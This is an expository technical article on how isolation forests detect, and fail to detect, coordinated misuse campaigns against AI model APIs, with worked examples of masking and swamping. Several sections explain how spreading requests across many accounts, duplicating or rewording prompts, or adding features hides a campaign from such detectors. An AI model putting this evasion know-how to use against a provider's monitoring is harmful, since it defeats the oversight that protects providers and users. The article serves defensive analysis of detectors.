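# Masking and swamping when isolation forests are used to detect coordinated misuse of AI model APIs

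## Coordinated misuse and two ways an anomaly detector can fail

An isolation forest is an algorithm for finding unusual points in data, introduced in 2008 by Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou. It repeatedly cuts the data at random places and gives a high score to any point that is separated from the rest after only a few cuts. Liu, Ting and Zhou also described two ways the score can fail. In masking, anomalies go undetected because many of them lie close together. In swamping, normal points and anomalies lie too close together for the algorithm to distinguish them. Both failures matter for a fairly new problem in computer security, the misuse of AI models by operators who work through hundreds or thousands of accounts at once.

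### Accounts, request logs and campaigns

Developers of large language models sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own program send text to the model and receive the answer. A script can send thousands of requests an hour. Each customer's account has a secret key, a payment method and usually a limit on requests per minute. For every request, the provider can record the account, the time, the network address, the length of the prompt and answer, and often the text itself. These records form the request log, the main material a provider can search for misuse.

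A campaign is misuse of a model by one operator through many accounts. The operator may want help with malware or fraud, or may want to distill the model, which means training a weaker model on its answers. Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes misuse when a competitor collects the answers against the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three such campaigns, which together drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

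The operator uses many accounts because a single account with that volume would run into its rate limit and top any list of heavy users. If the operator spreads 300,000 requests over 300 accounts, each account sends 1,000, about what a small software firm might send in a day. A ban also does less damage, because another account can take over the work. The requests are also hard to identify one at a time. Anthropic published a prompt of the kind it saw, which casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that. The purpose becomes clear only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

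### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A provider with many past requests labeled "campaign" or "benign" could train a classifier on them, but it usually has no such data for the next campaign. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) point out in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* that attackers constantly change their strategies, so old labels lose their value. Unsupervised anomaly detection needs no labels. It scores how unusual each point is and flags every point whose score passes a threshold.

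That procedure does not measure harm, and a harmful request can be ordinary just as a harmless one can be very strange. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) therefore warn in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* that accurate anomaly detection does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious activity.

Before a detector can score a request or an account, someone has to turn it into a list of numbers. This is easy for properties such as requests per hour, average prompt length and time of day. The text itself is usually turned into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. "Summarise this contract" and "Give me the gist of this agreement" share hardly any words, but their embeddings are close together and far from the embedding of a request for a cake recipe. An operator who rewords one template a thousand times therefore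 produces a thousand points in one small region. Emmott and colleagues observe that, without labels, a user can define the task only by choosing the features. A detector that receives only request counts, for example, cannot use the similarity of the prompts.

The threshold then determines how many mistakes of each kind the detector makes. Zohrevand and Glässer give the two standard measures. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal points that it flags. A looser threshold flags more points, which raises both rates.

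A false-alarm rate that sounds small can still sink a monitor. Emmott and colleagues cite estimates that in many security applications only one point in 100,000 or in a million is an anomaly of interest. Take a service with a million accounts, ten of which belong to a campaign. A detector that catches all ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, also flags about 10,000 benign accounts, so that only one flagged account in a thousand deserves attention. (Emmott and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for another quantity, the share of flagged points that are benign. In this example that share is 99.9 percent. The 1 percent is the more usual meaning.)

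### "Few and different"

Liu's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection using isolation* (2011), describes anomalies as "few in number and different" from normal data, and argues that these two properties make them easy to isolate. This is a sensible starting point for detecting a stolen credit card or a failing sensor. The prompts in a coordinated misuse campaign may well be different from other people's, but there can be too many of them to count as few.

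Anomalies can be "few" in two senses, which Emmott and colleagues treat as separate properties of a data set. Relative frequency is the share of all points that are anomalies, and clusteredness is how closely the anomalies crowd together. High frequency alone can defeat a detector that relies on anomalies being rare. According to Zohrevand and Glässer, such detectors normally do well when anomalies make up 1 to 10 percent of the data, but may fail against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a server offline), where the share can exceed 30 percent. A campaign against a large AI provider need not approach that share. Its accounts can produce a tiny part of all traffic and still outnumber other accounts in the small region of the data where their requests lie.

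A detector much simpler than an isolation forest can show the effect. Suppose it scores each account by the distance between its embedding and the nearest other account's embedding. One account with odd prompts has no near neighbour and gets a high score. If the operator spreads the same prompts over 300 accounts, each has 299 close neighbours and its score drops almost to zero, although the prompts are just as odd. Measuring the distance to the 300th neighbour instead would restore the high scores, but somebody would have to know to choose 300. The same change would also give high scores to an honest group of 200 customers with an unusual shared task.

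The operator does not have to intend this. Zohrevand and Glässer note that anomalies can cluster because most attacks provoke the same reaction in the system under attack.

### Where the two words come from

Statisticians had met the difficulty of choosing the right number long before anyone built an isolation forest. A worked example in NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page from the US standards institute, uses 54 numbers, most of them between 0 and 4, with three values somewhat apart at the top: 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The test statistic is the distance of the most extreme value from the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

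R = max |xᵢ − x̄| / s

All 54 numbers together have a mean of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.18, which gives R = 3.12 for the value 6.01. This is below the 5 percent cut-off of 3.16, so an analyst who tests one value at a time finds no outlier and stops. But the three large values have raised both the mean and the standard deviation. The other 51 numbers have a mean of 2.13 and a standard deviation of 0.89, which puts the three large values 3.6, 3.7 and 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

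This is masking in its original sense. The fix in the example is to remove the most extreme value, recompute the test statistic, and repeat up to a preset limit, whatever the result at each step. At the second step the statistic is 2.94, below the cut-off of 3.15, so there is still no detection. At the third it is 3.18, above the cut-off of 3.14, and the procedure declares three outliers.

In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) give a general definition of masking, in which one outlier masks another if a test identifies the second only when the first is absent. They quote a classic text saying that statistics that are good at finding one outlier generally become much weaker when there are several. In their own simulations, masking is worse when the outliers form a tight cluster, a case they say the literature seldom considers,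 than when they lie at scattered distances. When they drew 45 points from the main distribution and 5 from a narrow band, the most powerful method explicitly modelled a second group, so it did not require each point to be extreme by itself.

Swamping is the opposite error. In Wheatley and Sornette's definition, an outlier swamps a normal point if a test flags the normal point only because the outlier is also present. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts that together send 300,000 requests a day. One account sends 100,000 of them, and the next busiest sends 900. A test of the top two accounts' combined share of traffic flags both because that share is 34 percent, though the second account contributes only 0.3 percent. Wheatley and Sornette consider swamping less serious than masking, which can prevent a test from finding any outliers. That ranking suits scientific data analysis better than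 API monitoring, where customers may lose access because of a false alarm.

### What isolation forests changed

Liu, Ting and Zhou adopted both terms in their 2008 paper and its longer 2012 version. They kept masking close to its original meaning, which is that anomalies become hard to detect when there are too many of them. In an isolation forest, this happens because a large, dense cluster of anomalies takes many cuts to break up. Other work on these forests uses the word similarly. *PIDForest* (2019), which proposes a rival method, applies it to anomalies that repeat many times in the data.

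Liu, Ting and Zhou define swamping as statisticians do, as wrongly taking normal points for anomalies, but they give it a different cause. When normal points lie too close to anomalies, the algorithm needs more cuts to separate the anomalies, and the two become harder to tell apart. This can happen without an outlier distorting an average. Closeness can also cause the opposite error. An anomaly that takes more cuts to isolate gets a lower score, so if the threshold stays the same, the detector will probably miss it. If the provider loosens the threshold to catch that anomaly, the detector also flags its normal neighbours, which produces the false alarms.

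Emmott and colleagues extended "swamping" to include attackers deliberately blending in with normal points. Zohrevand and Glässer keep the statistical definition, in which other events make a normal one look anomalous. The broad sense is useful for traffic to an AI model because it covers both normal points that are mistaken for anomalies and cases where nobody can tell the two apart because they lie close together.

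### Four kinds of anomaly

How exposed a detector is to either failure depends on where the anomalies lie, in relation to each other and to the normal data.

Scattered anomalies are far from one another as well as from everything else. On a given day, one customer's broken script might send the same empty prompt 50,000 times, while another customer submits an entire parish register in Old Norse. Clustered anomalies are odd in the same way, which creates a risk of masking. An example is 300 accounts that all ask for step-by-step solutions to one narrow type of programming problem, using variations of one template.

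The other distinction is between global and local anomalies. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) call an anomaly global if it differs significantly from the whole data set, and local if it differs from its own neighbourhood. An account that sends 200,000 requests an hour is a global anomaly if no other account on the service exceeds 5,000. For a local anomaly, suppose a homework-help company's accounts each send between 40 and 45 requests an hour, and an account with similar prompts sends 90. That rate is unusual among its neighbours but ordinary for the whole service, where coding tools send anything from ten requests an hour to several thousand. Local anomalies have normal points close by, which is the condition for swamping in the isolation forest sense.

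The two distinctions are independent, so a campaign can be both clustered and local, with many accounts that closely resemble each other and resemble a legitimate group of customers almost as closely. Cao and colleagues also describe group anomalies, sets of points that are abnormal as a whole, and their examples include a series whose members are individually normal. The data-analyst prompt comes close to that. If no single request is unusual, scoring single requests more accurately won't reveal the misuse.

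Emmott and colleagues built 24,800 test data sets from 19 public collections, varying how closely the anomalies resembled normal points, how rare they were, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant features the data contained. These properties affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. None of the collections held API traffic, and there seems to be no public test of an isolation forest on coordinated requests to a language model. The available evidence consists of measurements of isolation forests on other data and separate reports about the monitors that providers run. From this, one has to infer whether masking and swamping are faults of one algorithm, which a better algorithm could remove, or of any monitor that looks for unusual traffic.

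## How an isolation forest scores a data point

An isolation forest takes a table of numbers with one row for each request or account and one column for each feature. Each of its many trees records a series of random cuts through a small sample of the rows, and the forest averages the trees' results.

### From traffic to a table

The provider decides what a row stands for. A row for a single request might contain the prompt's length, its embedding and the time since the account's previous request. A row for an account might summarize a day or a week of activity, with features such as requests per hour, the typical pause between requests, and the average prompt length and embedding. The choice affects what can look unusual. If one account sends the same prompt 1,000 times, a table of requests gains 1,000 similar rows, while a table of accounts has a single row with a high request volume.

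The forest can use only the information in the table, and the form of each feature matters. If 300 accounts pay with the same credit card, the card number would be a poor feature, because a cut between low and high card numbers separates customers arbitrarily. A count of the accounts that share the card would be more useful, since a high count is a reason for suspicion.

Cao and colleagues caution that isolation methods suit structured, numerical data and may not be appropriate when applied directly to text or images. They describe a variant, deep isolation forest, that first passes such data through neural networks with random weights, then builds the trees on the networks' output.

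### Building a tree

Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, which proposes a related detector, summarise the original algorithm. For each tree, it works as follows:

1. Draw ψ rows at random from the table.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Find the smallest and largest values of that feature among the rows, and pick a cut at random between them, with every position equally likely.
4. Send the rows below the cut to one side and the rows above it to the other.
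5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each side until a group has only one row, all its rows are identical, or the number of successive cuts reaches a height limit.

The path length h(x) is the number of cuts between the full sample and the group where row x ends up. Every cut position is equally likely, so a cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap between rows than in a narrow one. A row with a lot of empty space around it therefore tends to be alone after a few cuts.

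The height limit saves computation on rows that are clearly not anomalies. The pseudocode in *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) sets the limit at log₂ ψ, rounded up. For 256 rows this is 8, the number of cuts needed to isolate each row if every cut divided its group in half. Real cuts are less even, so some groups still contain several rows when the algorithm stops. The tree stores the size of each unfinished group, and the algorithm adds c(size), an estimate of how many more cuts it would have taken to isolate a row in that group. A row that shares its group with 19 others after eight cuts gets a path length of 8 + c(20), or about 13.2. All 20 rows get the same value from that tree, even if some are much odder than others.

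### From path length to score

The estimate comes from binary search trees, a standard way of storing numbers in which smaller values go to the left and larger ones to the right. An isolation tree has the same structure. The average number of steps in a search for a value that such a tree does not contain is

c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

where n is the number of points in the tree and H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/i, roughly ln(i) + 0.577. This gives c(2) = 1, c(9) = 3.66 and c(256) = 10.25. The same quantity serves to normalise the score, because path lengths grow with the size of the sample:

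s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

E[h(x)] is the path length of x averaged over all the trees, and n is the number of points in each tree, so n = ψ when the trees use subsamples. A row whose average path length equals c(n) scores 0.5. Shorter paths move the score towards 1, which marks a likely anomaly, and longer paths move it towards 0. If all rows score about 0.5, none of them stands out. Even the most isolated row needs one cut, so the score can't reach 1, and with 256 points per tree the highest possible score is 0.93.

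*Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests 0.5, a natural midpoint, as a possible threshold, but the formula does not guarantee that benign rows score below it.

### Usual settings and running cost

The original recommendation is ψ = 256 and 100 trees, and software still follows it. By default, MATLAB draws 256 rows per tree without replacement, or uses all the rows if there are fewer. Its documentation recommends small samples partly because they help with dense anomalies and anomalies close to normal points. Cao and colleagues advise tuning ψ to the data, with values from 2 to 1,024, and fixing the number of trees at 100 or 200, since more trees make the scores more stable but take longer.

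The algorithm needs little enough computation and memory to run on very large request logs. Liu, Ting and Zhou's 2008 paper, *Isolation Forest*, emphasises that the running time grows only linearly with the amount of data. With the usual settings, scoring a row takes at most 800 comparisons, eight in each of 100 trees, however many accounts the service has. A tree with 256 end points has 511 nodes, so the forest needs about 51,000, which fits easily in memory.

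In Szalai and Horváth's tests, an isolation forest took 0.19 seconds on a data set of 19,020 points with ten features, while a one-class support vector machine, an older type of detector, took 7.6 seconds. The isolation forest took at most 3.3 seconds on each of their benchmark data sets. Extra features add little computing time because each cut uses only one of them.

On the smaller data sets in the same comparison, the isolation forest narrowly had the highest average AUC of 13 methods, at 0.756. This means that a randomly chosen anomaly outscored a randomly chosen normal point about three times in four. When Szalai and Horváth repeated the runs with different random numbers, the AUC varied by about 2 percent, so two forests built on the same data can rank accounts somewhat differently.

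### Nine accounts on a line

A small example with nine accounts and one feature, the average pause between requests, shows where the scores come from. Eight benign accounts have pauses of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 17 seconds. The ninth belongs to an attacker whose script sends requests without a break, so its pause is 0. Every tree uses all nine accounts and has no height limit.

The first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 17. It has a 10/17 (59 percent) chance of landing between 0 and 10, which isolates the attacker at 0 immediately. If it lands at 14.3 instead, the attacker is still grouped with the accounts at 10 to 14, and a second cut at, say, 3 isolates it. The benign account at 13 has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it takes at least two cuts.

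Nobody has to build thousands of trees to find the averages. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the expected path length, which they call the expected depth, when there is a single feature. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, had already found an analytical expression for the score as the number of trees goes to infinity. In Zheng and colleagues' version, with the points in ascending order x₁ < x₂ < ... < xₙ, the expected path length of xᵢ is

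h̄(xᵢ) = Σ (from j = 2 to i) (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σ (from j = i+1 to n) (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first sum has one term for each gap to the left of xᵢ, and the second has one for each gap to its right. Each term is the width of the gap divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end. Szalai and Horváth, who found a shorter proof, compare this ratio to the apparent size of the gap as seen from xᵢ, which is larger when the gap is wider or closer.

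Each term is also a probability. A cut must eventually separate xᵢ from the point at the far end of any gap to its right, and the first cut between the two points does so. That cut is equally likely to land anywhere between them, so the probability that it lands in the gap is the gap's width divided by the distance between the two points. If it lands there, the gap contributes one cut to the path of xᵢ, but if it lands closer to xᵢ, the gap ends up on the other side of the cut and contributes nothing. The sum of these probabilities over all gaps is the expected number of cuts.

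For the attacker at 0, the first sum is empty, because there are no points to its left. The second is

10/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13 + 1/14 + 1/15 + 1/16 + 1/17 = 1.51

The wide gap next to the attacker contributes a full cut, and the seven gaps between benign accounts together add only about half a cut. For the benign account at 17, the second sum is empty. The wide gap now contributes 10/17, and the seven narrow gaps contribute 1/7 + 1/6 + ... + 1/1 = 2.59, for a total of 3.18. Dividing by c(9) = 3.66 and applying the score formula gives these results for all nine accounts:

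| Pause in seconds | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attacker) | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.59 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 4.36 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 4.62 | 0.42 |
| 13 | 4.69 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 4.63 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 4.45 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 4.08 | 0.46 |
| 17 | 3.18 | 0.55 |

Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.75 catches the attacker without a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 would also flag two of the eight benign accounts, those at 10 and 17, because they are at the edges of their group. The attacker's high score depends on it being alone, since each additional account near 0 would add a large term to its path length.

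A point's score depends on its position as well as its distance from other points. Suppose four benign accounts have pauses of 0 to 3 seconds, four have pauses of 23 to 26 seconds, and the attacker is at 13. The attacker is still 10 seconds from its nearest neighbours, but isolating it now takes a cut on each side. Its expected path length rises to 2.50, and its score falls to 0.62. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that a forest ranks a lone anomaly between two groups first only if its distance from both grows with the square root of the number of normal points.

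A real forest has a finite number of trees, so its averages differ a little from the exact values. In the nine-account example, the attacker's path length has a standard deviation of about 0.69 across trees, so the average of 100 trees is typically off by about 0.07, which hardly changes the score. Zheng and colleagues checked their formula against forests of 100 to 1,000 trees, using artificial data and single features from three real data sets, and the error shrank quickly as they added trees.

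### Accounts outside the sample

Every tree included all nine accounts, but on a large service each tree includes only a small sample. If a provider with a million accounts builds 100 trees from 256 accounts each, about 97 percent of the accounts are in none of the trees. They still get scores, because the recorded cuts can be applied to any account's row until it reaches an end point.

Zheng and colleagues also worked out the expected path length for such a point with one feature. Between two sampled points, it changes linearly from one point's value to the other's. A new account with a pause of 5 seconds is halfway between the attacker at 0 and the benign account at 10, so its expected path length is 2.55 and its score is 0.62. Beyond the outermost sampled point, the expected path length stays constant. An account with a pause of 1,000 seconds gets the same score as the one at 17, which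 is 0.55, because no tree has a cut above 17 to separate them.

The attacker can benefit from this too. If the trees contain only the eight benign accounts, the attacker at 0 follows the same path as the benign account at 10, and both score 0.59. The score reflects that the attacker is at the edge of the data, but not how far outside it lies. Only trees that include the attacker, or another account near it, can tell the two accounts apart.

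### Several features

There is no known formula of this kind for two or more features. In October 2026, Szalai and Horváth still described the exact solution as unknown. Zheng and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example of five points in a plane, where the expected path length already takes at least six different forms depending on how the points are arranged. A cut can also change which features are available for the next one, because a feature drops out once all the remaining rows have the same value for it.

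Two shortcuts for calculating the path length fail when there is more than one feature. Take the four points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). Calculating the path length separately for each feature and averaging the results gives 492/288 for the first point, instead of the correct 491/288. Adding up the contributions from the left and the right, as in one dimension, gives 744/288 for the third point, instead of 745/288. The errors are tiny here, but they rule out a simple extension of the one-dimensional formula. For real accounts, the provider has to build the trees and count the splits.

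The choice of features affects the score. Taking the logarithm of a feature makes a difference, but changing its unit, for example from seconds to minutes, does not, because the cuts depend only on relative distances within a feature. If eight accounts send 10 to 17 requests an hour and a ninth sends 1,000, the first cut isolates the ninth with a probability of 99 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the probability is 88 percent.

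Irrelevant features have a larger effect. In the nine-account example, the first cut isolates the attacker 59 percent of the time. If the provider adds nine more features, all of which place the attacker in the middle of the range, the first cut uses the pause between requests only one time in ten, so it isolates the attacker 5.9 percent of the time.

Embeddings make this a practical problem. If the provider adds an embedding of 1,000 numbers to a table that contains the request rate, each cut has a 1 in 1,001 chance of using the request rate. An account passes through at most 800 cuts across 100 trees with a height limit of eight, so on average fewer than one of these cuts would compare its request rate with anyone else's. An account could send a hundred times as many requests as any other and its score would barely change. To avoid this, the provider could build one forest for the traffic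 counts and another for the text, or reduce the embedding to a few numbers before building the trees.

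## Masking: why many similar requests look ordinary

In the nine-account example, the attacker stood out because no other account had a pause near 0 seconds. An operator can change that by running the same script from several accounts.

### From one attacker to four

Suppose the operator adds three accounts, with pauses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The eight benign accounts still have pauses of 10 to 17 seconds, and every tree still uses all the accounts. By the formula of Zheng and colleagues, the expected path length of the attacker at 0 rises from 1.51, when it was the operator's only account, to 3.31. The three new accounts have path lengths of 3.99, 4.01 and 3.36. The benign account at 17 barely changes, from 3.18 to 3.19, but it now has the shortest path of all twelve accounts and so is ranked the most suspicious.

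The change is gradual, as the formula shows when the operator adds the accounts one at a time:

| Attackers | Shortest path among them | Longest path among them | Benign account at 17 | Attackers ranked below that account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 3.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.51 | 3.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 3.19 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 4.01 | 3.19 | 4 |

With three attackers, only the middle one, which has another attacker on each side, gets a longer path than the benign account at 17. With four attackers, the two in the middle also get longer paths than the benign account at 10, which has a path length of 3.62.

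The scores are now too close together for any threshold to work well. The benign account at 17 scores 0.59, the two outer attackers 0.58, and the two inner ones 0.52. A threshold low enough to catch all four attackers also flags two of the eight benign accounts.

Even so, the ranking as a whole is better than chance. The attackers have an average path length of 3.67, against 4.22 for the benign accounts. If we pair each attacker with each benign account, the attacker ranks as more suspicious in 26 of 32 pairs, an AUC of 0.81. That would be a respectable result in a benchmark, but an analyst with time to investigate only the top-ranked account would still investigate an innocent customer.

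### Why a tighter cluster is no easier to find

One might expect the attackers to give themselves away by being so close together, since the benign accounts are a full second apart and the attackers only a tenth of a second. The formula rules this out. Each gap contributes its width divided by the distance to its far end. If m attackers are evenly spaced at a distance ε, the gaps inside the cluster contribute the following to the path length of an attacker at the end:

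ε/ε + ε/2ε + ε/3ε + ... + ε/((m−1)ε) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(m−1) = H(m−1)

The spacing ε cancels out, so three accomplices on one side of an attacker add H(3) = 1.83 cuts whether they are a tenth of a second apart or a millionth. If an attacker has *a* accomplices on one side and *b* on the other, they add H(*a*) + H(*b*) cuts, which is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for the two inner attackers. If the spacing is uneven, the sums change but still depend only on the ratios between the distances.

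Szalai and Horváth regard this cancellation as a strength and carry it over to their own detector. With it, a point in a sparse cloud of normal data can be rated as normal as a point in a dense one. But it also protects a cluster of attackers from detection, because the trees treat the cluster like any other group of its size.

The harmonic numbers grow slowly, so doubling the number of accounts adds about 0.7 cuts to the path of an attacker at the end of the cluster and about 1.4 to the path of one in the middle. The first few added accounts therefore provide the most cover per account. For an attacker at the end, the second account adds a whole cut to the path, while the hundredth adds about a hundredth of a cut.

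No cut can separate exact duplicates, so the algorithm adds an estimate, c(m), to the path length of each row in a group of m identical rows. If all four attackers have a pause of exactly 0, each has a path length of 1.51 + c(4) = 1.51 + 2.17 = 3.68. This is longer than the paths of the benign accounts at 17 (3.18) and at 10 (3.59), so those two accounts now rank as more anomalous than all four attackers.

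For evenly spaced attackers, c(m) is exactly the average amount that the cluster adds to its members' path lengths. With four attackers, the average of 1.83, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.83 is 2.17. Duplication therefore leaves the total unchanged but spreads it equally, so no accounts at the ends are more exposed than the rest. In a log of requests, duplicates could be the same prompt sent 1,000 times. In a log of accounts, they could be accounts whose features the provider has rounded to the same values.

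### Counting points instead of measuring density

Kai Ming Ting, one of the algorithm's inventors, and two colleagues used the cancellation as the basis of a broader argument about what isolation forests measure. Their paper forms part of a report to a US Air Force research office. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* (Ting, 2010) distinguishes density, the number of points per unit of space, from mass, the number of points in a region whatever its size or shape. Many older detectors flag points in regions of low density or points far from their neighbours, which is much the same thing. The paper argues that an isolation forest flags points in regions of low mass.

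The two measures rank small, tight groups differently. In one of the paper's examples, there is a dense cluster of 20 points and a sparse cloud of 1,000. A detector based on density or nearest neighbours ranks members of the large cloud as more anomalous because they are further apart. One based on mass ranks the 20 first, which is sensible if anomalies are supposed to be few. When the small group is also the sparser one, all the measures give the same order, which is why density works well for scattered anomalies. Ting and colleagues call the failure on dense clusters a loophole for fraudsters, who could make abnormal card transactions look normal by carrying out many of them in a short burst.

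This explains why an isolation forest copes better with clusters than a density-based detector does, but relying on mass gives only limited protection against masking. An operator who cannot hide accounts by making them more alike can still hide them by adding more. Path length also depends on where an account lies in the data. In the twelve-account example, the attackers' group has half the mass of the benign group, and its members have shorter paths on average. But the benign account at 17 is at the edge of the data, which shortens its path more than its seven neighbours lengthen it.

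### How far away a cluster has to be

Masking weakens as the attackers get farther from the benign data. If the four attackers were 1,000 seconds away from the benign accounts instead of about 10, the benign gaps would add almost nothing to their path lengths. Isolating the two outer attackers would take about 2.8 cuts and the two inner ones about 3.5, compared with about 3.6 for the benign account at 17. All four attackers would rank ahead of every benign account, but the inner two only narrowly.

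Zheng and colleagues turn this into a general result. For m anomalies clustered at one edge of the data, the gap between the cluster and the normal points must be larger than the order of

m²κ

where κ is the largest distance between neighbouring points divided by the smallest, leaving out the gap itself. It measures how uneven the spacing is. The gap a forest needs thus grows with the square of the number of anomalies.

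The required gap grows with the square of m because of the attacker in the middle of the cluster. It has about m/2 other attackers on each side, and each side adds roughly ln(m/2) cuts, for a total of 2 ln(m/2). Moving the cluster further away reduces the number of cuts, because the gaps between benign accounts then contribute less. If the cluster's gap is g times the normal spacing, the reduction is about ln(g), compared with the benign account at the far edge. The reduction exceeds the addition only when g is of the order of m².

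Suppose 10,000 benign accounts are spaced one unit apart, and a separate cluster of attackers has the same spacing. By the path-length formula, 11 attackers must be about 136 units from the benign accounts before every attacker ranks above every benign account. With 21 attackers, the gap must be about 514 units, so roughly doubling the number of attackers nearly quadruples the required gap.

The theorem applies to a single feature and to trees that use all the data without a height limit. It requires that the anomalies be far fewer than the normal points and that no value repeat, so it does not apply to exact duplicates. It also assumes that κ is at least about the square root of the number of points. This last condition is mild, since Zheng and colleagues found only 13 features that violated it among more than 930,000 without repeated values in a public collection of data sets.

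The theorem also describes the worst case. Success means that every anomaly has a shorter expected path than every normal point. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that detection fails for some arrangement of the points, and it may still succeed for others. A provider that needs to catch only a few of a campaign's accounts, because it can trace the rest through a shared payment method, could succeed with a smaller gap.

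For comparison, the same paper analyses a detector that scores each point by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. This detector needs a gap of order kδ, where δ is the difference between the largest and smallest spacing. The required gap grows only in proportion to k, an advantage over the isolation forest. However, the theorem requires k to be much larger than the number of anomalies and much smaller than the number of normal points.

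The ranking of the twelve accounts depends heavily on k. With k = 3, each attacker's nearest neighbours are the other three attackers, at an average distance of at most 0.2 seconds. No benign account has an average below 1.3 seconds, so the attackers are the four least suspicious accounts. With k = 4, each attacker's average includes a benign account about 10 seconds away. The attackers' averages rise to between 2.55 and 2.65 seconds, just above the highest benign value of 2.5, and they become the four most suspicious accounts. The isolation forest doesn't require choosing k and fails less abruptly, but it doesn't completely succeed in this example either.

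### Clusters that an isolation forest still finds

A provider can't count on a wide gap. In *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2010) note that clustered anomalies are often dense and close to normal points, and propose a variant of the isolation forest meant to separate them even when they are. But the original algorithm can also detect some clusters, even very large ones.

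Masking does not seem to depend only on the number of identical attacks. The http data from the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, describe connections to web servers by three features, and 2,091 of the 2,211 attacks have the same values on all three. An isolation forest still had an AUC of 1.000, after rounding, in Szalai and Horváth's tests on these data.

Sample size explains much of this. The data set has about 567,000 rows, so a tree built from 256 of them contains one attack on average. The copies rarely end up in the same tree, and each tree isolates its one attack as if there were no others. In a tree that used all the rows, the 2,091 identical attacks would add c(2,091), or about 14 cuts, to their path lengths. Masking therefore depends on the number of copies in each sample. A campaign that produced 2 percent of the rows in a table would put about five rows in each tree, enough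 to cause the masking in the four-account example.

Benchmark designers can easily remove this problem by accident. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) compared 32 algorithms on 52 data sets, after deleting all duplicate rows because many detectors cannot handle them. That left only 72 of the http attacks, among about 222,000 rows. The isolation forest's average AUC was 0.764, close to the best result of 0.773. But that average is weak evidence of how the algorithm handles repeated attacks, because the repeats were removed before the test.

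A provider that cleaned its request log in the same way would unmask a prompt that an operator had sent 1,000 times, because only one copy would be left. But the provider would also lose the repetition, which is the best evidence of a campaign, unless it kept the count as a feature. An operator could also avoid the deletion by changing a word in each prompt.

### Benchmarks that vary the clustering

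Some benchmarks deliberately vary how tightly the anomalies cluster. Emmott and colleagues did this in a 2013 version of their work, which used 4,369 test data sets. They built tight clusters by picking an anomaly at random and adding the anomalies closest to it. They describe such clusters as a "known weakness" of isolation forests, but the isolation forest still ranked in the top three of six detectors on 17 of the 19 underlying collections, more often than any other detector. Anomalies were harder to find when they were more tightly clustered, but there was little sign that this hurt some detectors much more than others.

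A larger study using the same approach, *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), did find such a difference. It ran eight detectors on 25,685 test data sets. The isolation forest did best overall, but angle-based outlier detection did best on the data sets with highly clustered anomalies. This method looks at the directions in which a point's neighbours lie. If they all lie in similar directions, the point is probably on the outside of the data. The table also includes the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. The AUC values are converted from the study's averages. Lift measures how strongly the anomalies are concentrated near the top of the ranking, and a random order has a lift of 1.

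| Detector | AUC, all data sets | AUC, clustered anomalies | Lift, all data sets | Lift, clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.75 | 0.68 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.72 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.72 | 0.68 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The isolation forest's lift falls more sharply than its AUC, which is bad for an API monitor because analysts can review only the top of the list. This resembles the twelve-account example, where the ranking was good on average but put the wrong account first.

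However, the study called anomalies "highly clustered" whenever the normal points' variance was more than about 1.3 times theirs, which is a low threshold. Hundreds of accounts using one template could be far more alike than that. But the study suggests that how tightly anomalies cluster matters less than how many there are. In a regression predicting AUC across all eight detectors, leaving out the share of anomalies reduced the explained variance by 7.1 percentage points, while leaving out clusteredness reduced it by only 1.1. This is the expected result for an isolation forest if the width of a cluster cancels out and the number of points does not.

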